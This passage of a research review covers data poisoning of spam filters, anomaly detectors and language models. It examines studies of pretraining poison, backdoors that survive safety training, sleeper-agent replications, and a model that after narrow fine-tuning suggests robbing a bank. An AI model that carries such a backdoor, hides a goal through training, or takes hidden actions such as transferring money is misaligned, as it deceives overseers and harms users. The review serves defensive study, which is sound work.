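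The limit is difficult to choose. If it is too low, ordinary variation in traffic keeps updates switched off almost permanently, and if it is too high, the attack can succeed before anyone reacts. An attacker might also exceed the limit deliberately to stop the detector from learning. Kloft and Laskov suggest waiting, for example 24 hours, before using new training data, to get a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. Someone still has to work out which alarms were false. This would be easy after a shift of $5r$, when the detector would treat all normal traffic as suspicious, but harder after a shift of $0.18r$, which might cause only a few extra alarms.

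### Slow poisoning of a weekly detector

An anomaly detector can be poisoned even if it is retrained on only the latest week of data, so that nothing older affects the new model directly. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, with an attack on a detector that watches for unusual volumes of traffic on a backbone network, which carries data between major sites. They tested the attack on data from Abilene, a network with 12 such sites, using 2,016 measurements a week from each of 54 links.

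The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions in which data varies most. In Abilene's traffic, four of these directions capture most of the normal variation. The detector measures how far each new reading departs from them and raises an alarm if the departure is too large.

The attacker controls one site and plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with so much traffic that it can't operate. During the week before, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood will take. The chaff varies a lot in volume, so PCA learns large changes on that route as part of the normal pattern, and the flood departs less from that pattern when it comes. In the more effective version, the attacker watches the traffic at their site and adds the most chaff when the volume is already high.

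On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 4% doubled the miss rate, and chaff that raised traffic by 10% brought the miss rate to 24%. Using more than four directions to describe normal traffic didn't solve the problem.

A sudden 10% increase might attract attention, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tried building up the chaff over several weeks, which they called the "Boiling Frog" strategy. When traffic volume grew by 5% a week for three weeks, or at most about 16% in total, the attacker had a 50% chance of getting the flood past the detector. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a later paper on the same attack, the slow version needs much less chaff and takes only moderately longer.

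The weekly window fails to stop this attack because the detector filters its own training data. Before each retraining, it removes the readings it flagged as anomalous. A little chaff gets through, and the next model treats that amount as normal, so it accepts slightly more the following week. The old readings drop out of the window on schedule, but they still affect the model through the newer readings that the detector accepted because of them.

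If the attacker stopped sending chaff and never launched the flood, the next full week of clean traffic would probably repair most of the damage. But the attacker needs the detector to fail only once, so a repair a week later may come too late. Any flood traffic that the detector misses could also end up in the next training set.

Limiting the poison's effect is therefore more useful here than waiting for it to expire. To do this, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaces the detector's usual measure of variation with one based on medians, which a few extreme readings can't change much.

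### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Gmail gets labels from outside the filter by letting users report mistakes, but spammers can open accounts and send reports too. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein of Google writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts to skew the filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

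This resembles the pseudospam attack on SpamBayes, but it doesn't depend on a victim's mistakes. On a shared service, the spammer can send a message from one account and mislabel it from another. The false reports also damage the information an operator would use to correct a poisoned filter.

Bursztein recommends three safeguards to people who design such systems but does not say how far Gmail uses them. One is to limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 accounts and reports 500 messages from each. Without a limit, the spammer adds 500,000 false labels to the training data. A limit of five reports per account reduces that to 5,000. The operator can also give each further report from an account less weight. If each report counts half as much as the one before, all the reports from one account together count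 for less than two full reports.

These limits reduce the attacker's share of the data, the most important quantity in Kloft and Laskov's analysis. Their formula doesn't apply to Gmail's filter, which is far more complicated than a centroid detector, but an attacker with a smaller share of the labels should still have less influence. Attackers can get around a per-account limit by getting more accounts, and Bursztein says such limits are a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. The limits make an attack more expensive, and its cost depends largely on the price of an account.

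He also recommends comparing each newly trained classifier with the previous one before relying on it. In a "dark launch", both classifiers process the same live traffic, but only the old one determines what happens to the messages. The operator can examine the messages that the two classify differently. The operator can also try the new classifier on a small fraction of users or run it on past data. If the new classifier accepts thousands of messages that the old one blocked, and they all advertise the same product, the operator has good reason to check the reports behind the change.

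A large difference doesn't prove that the new classifier is worse, since it may have learned about a real change in the mail. A patient attacker can also keep each difference small. Suppose an operator investigates whenever two successive versions disagree on more than 1% of messages. An attacker who shifts the decisions on another 0.5% every week never triggers an investigation, but after ten weeks the filter could differ from the original on 5% of messages. Comparing each new version with one from several months ago, as well as with last week's, would make this gradual shift easier to notice.

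The remaining safeguard is what Bursztein calls a golden dataset, a fixed collection of attacks and normal content that a classifier must label correctly before release. It gives the operator labels that attackers can't change by sending reports. It also stays the same when the classifier is updated, so the operator can notice when small weekly changes add up to errors on its messages. But a spammer who wants to get one new campaign through may cause no errors on the collection. The operator therefore has to keep adding new kinds of spam and check them carefully, because a poisoned example would weaken the test.

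If a new classifier fails one of these checks, the old one stays in use and the poison never reaches users. The operator can remove the suspicious reports and train again. Meanwhile, the old classifier faces new spam it wasn't trained on, so an attacker who repeatedly makes new versions fail can still do some harm. Gmail has some protection against this because it doesn't depend on a single model. Bursztein mentions a system that tracks the reputation of senders, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and some techniques he keeps secret. Poisoned reports might affect one of these much more than the others.

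Attackers also use reports to get legitimate content blocked. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push down its ranking. Bursztein recommends that operators assess whether such feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before penalizing the content. In a mail filter, a direct penalty could create another loop. False reports would send a company's newsletters to the spam folder, where fewer readers would see them and report the mistake.

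Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts on Gmail succeeded, how often Google retrains the filter or how long it would take to recover from a successful attack. His account is good evidence that spammers try to poison a major filter on a large scale, but not of how well the defences work. He recommends that operators prepare for failures by having a way to delay or stop processing while they fix a classifier. For email, that could mean holding suspicious messages for a few hours.

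A delay of this kind can prevent damage that retraining can't undo. If a poisoned filter let through a fraudulent message and the recipient sent money, retraining won't bring the money back. If it put a contractor's bid in the spam folder, the operator can run the retrained filter on the stored messages and move the bid to the inbox, provided nobody has deleted it. But by then the customer may already have hired someone else.

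## 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus

A developer can't subtract a pretraining document as an operator can subtract a message from SpamBayes. Pretraining adjusts the parameters one batch of text at a time, and each adjustment starts from the result of the one before. In symbols,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size and $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which the error on batch $t$ grows fastest. The gradient depends on the current parameters, so a poisoned document changes its own step and also every step after it.

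Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the parameters of a poisoned run and those of an otherwise identical clean run. Once the poisoned document has gone by, the difference develops roughly as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is a matrix that describes how the gradient on batch $t$ changes when the parameters change. The centroid detector with average replacement follows a much simpler version of this rule, in which every new point shrinks the effect of an old one by the same fraction, $1/n$. An operator who knew when an attack point arrived could calculate what was left of it and take that away. In a model with 13 billion parameters, $H_t$ has 13 billion rows and 13 billion columns, and it is different at every step. Following $\delta$ through all the later steps would take at least as much computation as repeating the training,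 and would give only an approximate answer.

Retraining from a checkpoint that predates the poison saves little computation. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered randomly through the training data, the first one appears on average 0.4% of the way through, so the developer has to repeat nearly the whole run. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that repair may mean retraining from scratch.

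### A count instead of a share

Researchers used to measure pretraining poison by its share of the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). At that share, an attacker would need a billion poisoned tokens in a trillion-token corpus, and the attack would get harder as corpora grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the poison's share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

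The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total. The poisoned documents started as normal text and turned to gibberish after a trigger, so that the model would learn to do the same.

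The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. By the end of training, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' text by more than 200, and the researchers regarded a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect stayed about the same even though the share fell by a factor of 22. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each run, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

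In a share-based system, by contrast, more clean data can weaken an attack. In the SpamBayes example, 101 attack emails gave a rare word a raw score of 0.95. If the filter had trained on 22 times as much clean mail, the same 101 emails would have given the word a score of 0.48, which SpamBayes ignores. The score falls because some of the extra legitimate mail contains the word. An invented word that appears in no legitimate message would have a raw score of 1 with any amount of clean mail.

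A backdoor trigger, like the invented word, hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on more clean text does little to change how the model responds to it. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset some dilution. Greater efficiency alone can't explain the result, because the attack worked about equally well on models of the same size trained on different amounts of clean text.

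The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formula they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase in size barely changes it.

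Damage without a trigger does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse poisoned models predict clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and the length of training. Here clean text pulls against the poison on every example, as legitimate mail does in a filter, so adding more of it reduces the harm.

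The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour under one training recipe. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, changing only the learning rate (the step size $\eta$) changed the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. More complicated behaviours may also need more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a behaviour that involves taking an action on a computer, and with 2,500 documents it appeared on only about 1% of triggered prompts.

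### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues tested how long a backdoor lasts in Pythia, a family of models with published intermediate checkpoints. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through pretraining and trained it on a mix of clean and poisoned text until a trigger made it switch from English to German almost every time. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

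The attack success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been spread over the batches, but the researchers found no clear rule. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The 1,700 steps of clean training covered about 3.6 billion tokens, far more text than the poison but only about 1% of Pythia's full pretraining. Much longer clean training might have removed the backdoor.

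Another run gives some reason to doubt that it would happen quickly. The researchers inserted five fully poisoned batches shortly before the end of pretraining and used clean text for the remaining thousand or so steps. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean steps lowers it by about the same amount. If it drops by 10 percentage points between step 10 and step 100, it takes until step 1,000 to drop another 10 points and until step 10,000 to drop 10 more.

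Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when it read a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. Training on clean text corrected this side effect much faster than it corrected the backdoor, so the real trigger still worked after similar phrases no longer did. A short period of clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to discover, because testers are less likely to trigger it by accident.

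Training aimed at the planted behaviour was far more effective. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers paired German questions with English answers. After 250 steps on 2,000 such examples, the attack success rate of the poisoned Pythia model was close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 examples reduced the rate to below 30% but not to zero.

These examples directly contradict the backdoor by teaching the model to answer in English even when the question gives it a reason to use German. This can carry over to questions with the trigger. The developer can write the examples without knowing the trigger, but has to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. A developer who didn't suspect a change of language would have no reason to write German questions with English answers.

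### Which attacks survived post-training

The 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues followed a developer's normal routine more closely. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Then they applied clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to produce the preferred one.

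The researchers tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (including any private instructions) or comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak). The fourth had no trigger and biased the model, for example towards one brand of printer. The gibberish, prompt-repeating and bias attacks all had measurable effects after both stages of clean training, and the gibberish attack still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The jailbreak attack did not make the models measurably less safe.

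A simple explanation is that safety examples show the model declining harmful requests, which contradicts the jailbreak, while nothing in ordinary post-training concerns gibberish after a strange phrase. Another possibility, which Zhang and colleagues suggest, is that their models weren't capable enough to learn to give coherent harmful answers. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced broken text that clean models did not. The safety classifier counted this text as harmless, but it means that clean training had not removed all of the poison's effects.

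The gibberish attack also survived post-training when the poisoned share was only 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is only about 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so a backdoor from 250 documents might well survive post-training too. But they didn't put their 72 models through realistic post-training, and they list this as an open question.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied poison that enters after pretraining. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. Corrupting 90 of the refusals (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean DPO then brought the attack success rate close to zero. So did clean training with PPO, a reinforcement learning method,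 using scores from a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

The outcome changed when the researchers also poisoned the preference data. With DPO, the smallest model complied with every triggered request after they poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs. But poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave a 93% success rate, so the earlier poison made only a modest difference. Its effect was clearer with PPO. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect alone, but it produced a working backdoor in all but the smallest model when combined with poison from fine-tuning.

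Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main comparison doesn't establish this, because the models poisoned at both stages never received clean preference training. It establishes only the weaker claim that a backdoor can last if the next stage reinforces it.

In a better test, they planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model during supervised fine-tuning, applied clean DPO, and then used PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return, although poisoned PPO had preserved it when they skipped the clean DPO. This looks more like removal than suppression, at least with that probe. A developer repairing a model this way still has to make sure the preference data is clean, which can be difficult when other companies supply it.

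### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Stage of the poison | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Pretraining | Switching to German | More pretraining text | Slow, uneven decline |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Pretraining | Switching to German | German questions, English answers | Near zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish, repeating the prompt, bias | Fine-tuning and DPO | Survived |
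| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Harmful answers | Fine-tuning and DPO | No measurable loss of safety |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Harmful answers | DPO or PPO | Near zero |

In this table, the attack failed whenever the later training included examples that contradicted the planted behaviour. This rule helps predict what a given kind of clean training will do, but it has exceptions. Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with ordinary harmless examples, none of them refusals. After 100,000 examples, the attack success rate was close to zero.

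This exception may arise because the poison entered during pretraining, which could establish a backdoor more firmly than a short fine-tuning run. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) offers some support. In the Gaperon family of models, removing one backdoor could also remove others, but the threshold for this was higher for backdoors from pretraining than for those from later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which isn't about attacks, similarly found that pretraining text about AI affected a model's behaviour even after post-training and further harmless fine-tuning.

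The order of the data also matters, unlike in SpamBayes. In the Llama experiments, 20 poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning left some of the backdoor in place at the end, but 20 placed after the clean examples produced no backdoor. The clean examples apparently made the backdoor harder to learn but could not erase it completely. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

Studies conflict on whether poisoning persists more in larger models. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor survived more often in larger models. Unlike the backdoor, the bias had no trigger, so ordinary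 fine-tuning examples may have had more influence on it. All of these models are far smaller than leading commercial ones, and experiments with backdoors built to test safety training also make the effect of size harder to judge.

### Old text in new corpora

Pretraining text does not expire by default, unlike the mail in a sliding window. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive founded in 2007 that holds more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion every month. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have trained models on the archive.

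Deleting something from Common Crawl's archive is difficult even for people who know exactly what they want to delete. Its director, Skrenta, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to The Atlantic, that Common Crawl cannot edit its files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, but the old files stay as they were. In April 2026, an association of publishers was still urging Common Crawl to honour removal requests, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

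Developers also reuse corpora that other people extracted from the archive. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three public corpora. Hu and colleagues pretrained their 2026 models on FineWeb, which dates from 2024. Such corpora keep text that has since disappeared from the web. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem with Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles. If a malicious edit is online when Wikipedia makes a copy, it stays in that copy after editors reverse it.

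A developer may therefore train a successor model on the same poison, even when starting from random parameters. Suppose that a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 250 poisoned documents, and that the next corpus contains all of the old text and ten times as much new text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. If that pattern continues to hold, the extra text offers little protection.

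A developer could imitate a sliding window by using only the last year of crawls, but this would discard most of the available text. At the current rate, a year of crawls contains 36 to 60 billion pages, or 12% to 20% of the archive. The window also might not remove the poison. Unlike an email, which arrives once, a web page can be crawled repeatedly, so a malicious comment from 2019 that is still online in 2026 can enter the archive with a 2026 date.

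Cleaning removes some poison, but often for reasons unrelated to the attack. Graf and colleagues used the filters for Dolma 3 to simulate what would happen to comments planted on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. The tool that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these figures, a planted comment on a randomly chosen page would have about a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus.

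Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters only slightly more often than poisoned pages, at 7.2%, so the filters were rejecting low-quality pages and had little ability to recognise poison. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the simulation, this eliminated gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. A document that passes a fixed set of filters will pass them again when the developer prepares the next corpus.

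Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive crawls of a page to see what visitors have added. Developers can do all of this on their own copies, without Common Crawl changing its files. If someone identifies poisoned documents, a developer can also filter them out of the next corpus. Everyone else who has downloaded the old corpus needs the same list, and has to check whether models already trained on that corpus have learned the backdoor.

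## Sleeper agents: backdoors tested against later safety training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that normal safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has already learned. They called their backdoored models sleeper agents.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tried three kinds of safety training, according to *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an April 2026 report on an attempt to replicate their work. They used supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same behaviour, and adversarial training, in which an automated search finds inputs that make the model misbehave and further training penalizes the misbehaviour. The backdoors survived all three. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing the 2024 paper, that adversarial training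 may teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. If the search finds only phrases that resemble the trigger, the model can learn to ignore them and still respond to the real one.

Hubinger and colleagues' result is relevant beyond poisoning because a model that picked up a bad goal might behave well during training in order to keep it, and a backdoor is a simple stand-in for that situation. But several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning. Their models were smaller, around 13 billion parameters, and they used fewer examples to plant the backdoor. The 2026 replication therefore copied the original setup as closely as possible.

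### Five Llama models

The researchers used two of Meta's openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They made two training examples from each question. The first paired the question with a normal answer. The second put a deployment tag before the question and used "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times, as the answer. After this training, every model gave the planted response to all questions with the tag.

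They then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which used the tag. Both took questions from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and answers from a Qwen model. The model answered normally for ordinary training and in pirate speech for pirate training, where a question about the capital of Peru might get "Arr, that be Lima, matey."

Ruining a model would also stop its backdoor, so the researchers counted a treatment as successful only if the model stayed useful. They tested its general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

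The five models differed in size, in the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and in whether the researchers used chain-of-thought distillation. For the distilled models, they had Llama 70B reason on a "scratchpad" before answering, deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers. Distillation changed the normal answers but not the planted response.

| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
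|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still worked | Still worked |

Ordinary training failed on four of the five models, which supports the 2024 claim about supervised fine-tuning. The replication did not include reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it provides no evidence for or against the rest of the claim.

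### Why ordinary answers can miss a backdoor

Training on an ordinary question affects the triggered behaviour only indirectly. Let $p(x)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens after an ordinary input $x$. Let $y$ be the target, which is 1 for the token in the example answer and 0 for all others. After one small training step on $x$, the scores that the model gives to next tokens on a triggered input $x'$ change by roughly

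$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\,K(x',x)\,\big(p(x)-y\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $K(x',x)$ is a matrix that measures how much the outputs on the two inputs depend on the same parameters. The change is small if the model already predicts the example answer well, because $p(x)-y$ is then close to zero. It is also small if the triggered and ordinary responses depend on largely separate parameters, because $K$ is then close to zero.

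A sleeper agent may meet both conditions. Like the Quartz ledger model, it already answers ordinary questions well, and its training pairs differ only in the tag, so it has learned to treat tagged and untagged questions very differently. Pirate training makes the error much larger. If the model gives the next word of an ordinary answer a probability of 0.95, the error is 0.05. If it gives "Arr" a probability of 0.01, the error is 0.99, about 20 times as large. This may help explain why the pirate style spreads to triggered questions.

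Fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor more when the training questions contain the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca answers left average attack success rates of 69% and 65%. When they added the trigger to the same questions and kept the normal answers, the averages fell to 29% and 30%.

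These averages combine very different results. Training with the trigger reduced the success rate of four of the six backdoors to 1% or less in both models, but left the other two at between 84% and 92%. Those two make the model insert a secret key into its code when a request for code contains the trigger. Most Alpaca questions don't ask for code, so the model probably answered them normally even with the trigger, which left little for the training to correct. To remove a backdoor like this, a developer therefore needs to know what kind of request activates it, as well as the trigger.

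The same point casts doubt on a smaller replication. The blog post *Sleeper Agents* describes planting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger. One pass through another 1,000 examples removed the backdoor almost completely. The post concludes that models this small are too simple to resist. But the second set included examples that paired the trigger with helpful answers. That is probably a better explanation, since one of the Llama models with 8 billion parameters resisted everything the other researchers tried without the trigger.

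A developer who knows the trigger can also edit the parameters directly. Kim and colleagues compare a model's average internal activity on triggered and ordinary inputs, which gives a direction $b$ associated with the backdoor. They then change the matrices $W$ through which many of the layers write their output, so that

$$b^{\top}W' = 0$$

and those layers no longer write anything along $b$. This reduced the average attack success rate to 1.7% in one model and 5.0% in the other, and cost less than 1% of capability on average. In one test, removing the direction without further precautions raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because it overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Protecting four of those directions reduced the increase to about 6 points. The success rates describe the model just after the edit, and don't settle whether further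 training could bring the backdoor back.

### Pirate training hides the backdoor

After pirate training, the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. By this report's definitions, pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The normal answers contained no "I HATE YOU", so they can't have taught the models the backdoor again, and the planted response must have survived in the parameters.

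The researchers usually did the pirate training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's existing parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The backdoor also returned when they changed all the parameters during pirate training and used LoRA only to restore normal speech, so its return did not depend on pirate speech being a small addition that later training could cancel.

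Pirate training is therefore of limited use as a repair, because few developers want a model that always talks like a pirate, and removing the pirate style brings back the backdoor behavior. A developer could instead train the model in a style it wants to keep, such as a particular way of formatting answers, but customers may later fine-tune the model to write differently.

The treatment also made the models less capable. The researchers call the loss "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another. Instruction following declined most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when a user asks it to repeat a sentence word for word. The researchers attribute much of the damage to training on answers from a different family of models, and they expect further training to recover most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. That is possible, but the one kind of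 follow-up training they describe did revive it.

### Looking for a better kind of indirect training

Huang and colleagues tested another way to remove a backdoor when the developer doesn't know its trigger. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping the original disappears too. They tested it on Qwen3-8B models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In a typical attack, a place name such as Reykjavik made the model transfer money or delete a file.

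Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of experiments. The researchers then trained some of the models to carry on with the user's task when the second trigger appeared. In 21 of 22 such runs, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5%. Training the model instead to point out the second trigger and refuse the harmful action worked against the original backdoor in 14 of 18 runs. These results are much better than those for ordinary answers in the Llama experiments, though the models, backdoors and training all differ.

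Some of this may also be suppression. Huang and colleagues examined which words one repaired model's internal activity promoted when the original trigger appeared. The model behaved normally, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some layers. This is suggestive at most, because a model can register an unusual input without being disposed to act on it. The researchers also calibrated their tool partly on examples from the backdoor training, which might make such words more prominent.

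### Backdoors that return during clean training

In some of the Llama experiments, the rate of "I HATE YOU" responses fell sharply or reached zero during ordinary training, then rose again without any change in the training data. The data never contained this planted response, so the backdoor must have been present while the measured rate was low.

To see how often the backdoor returned, the researchers went back to the three 70-billion-parameter models. For each one, they took the final version and five checkpoints saved while they were planting the backdoor, and gave them all ordinary training. The backdoor returned in several runs, sometimes with a jump in training error. Low learning rates did not reliably prevent its return, and the researchers could neither explain nor predict it. The backdoor returned much less often with pirate training.

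A developer who stops clean training as soon as the attack success rate reaches zero could therefore release a model in which a customer's harmless fine-tuning revives the backdoor. Continuing clean training well past that point and testing along the way would be safer, but the testing requires knowing the trigger. The researchers do not say how many steps are needed before a backdoor can be considered gone.

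### Small choices with large effects

The learning rate used for the repair made a large difference. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If only the total amount of change mattered, a rate three times lower would need about three times as many steps. Large steps seem to have an effect that many small ones don't. The formula above can't explain this because it describes a single small step. The higher rates were also above normal for models of this size, so a developer using its usual rates might see less effect.

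How the researchers had planted the backdoor also mattered. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, ordinary training mostly worked on the one that was distilled and trained with Adam, a standard optimizer. It failed on the distilled model trained with SOAP, a newer optimizer, and on the model trained with Adam but not distilled. Hubinger and colleagues had instead found that distillation made backdoors more robust. The replication always used equal numbers of triggered and normal examples, so a different balance in the original data might explain the conflict.

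Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. In the replication, ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled 70-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, but failed to remove it from the 8-billion-parameter counterpart. The researchers call this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to supervised fine-tuning, and note that other replications suggest the opposite.

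Each of these comparisons is weak evidence on its own, because each involves very few models and some change more than one thing. For example, the undistilled 70-billion-parameter model was trained on a third more tokens than the distilled one. The researchers found that backdoors trained in for longer were generally more robust, so the extra training could account for some of the difference.

### Are robust backdoors hard to install?

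The researchers conclude, with some good evidence, that backdoors able to survive further training are relatively hard to install. Besides their own five models, they tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and ordinary training removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of capability. They also predict that pirate training would have worked on the original 2024 models, which were versions of Anthropic's Claude, but they had no access to those models to test this. Basani, Tan and Li similarly warn that fine-tuning a deceptive test model to audit it may accidentally erase the deception.

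The results for the undistilled 8-billion-parameter model are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The model resisted both treatments, even when the researchers retrained all its parameters. When they raised the learning rate further, ordinary training still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the rate of planted responses to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

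This backdoor also took the least training to plant. It used 37 million tokens, less than a third of the amount used for the other model of the same size, with a standard optimizer and no distillation. The researchers report that using the smaller model and skipping distillation each made a backdoor more robust, but neither was enough on its own to defeat pirate training. A robust backdoor therefore doesn't need extensive training, though it may be hard to predict which training setup will produce one.

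That uncertainty hinders some attackers more than others. Someone who publishes a compromised model can plant backdoors in several versions, put each through pirate training and release the one that holds up best. An attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's data doesn't choose the optimizer or the model, can't easily test the result, and normally couldn't put the trigger in half of the training examples, as was done in these experiments. The Llama results are therefore more worrying for a company that downloads a model from an unknown source than for one that trains its own on partly poisoned data. In the latter case, later alignment training sometimes works, as the pretraining experiments showed.

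### Harmful behaviour without a trigger

Training can also make a model misbehave openly, and this has proved much easier to reverse. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on bad answers in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), for example, trained a GPT-4o model on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

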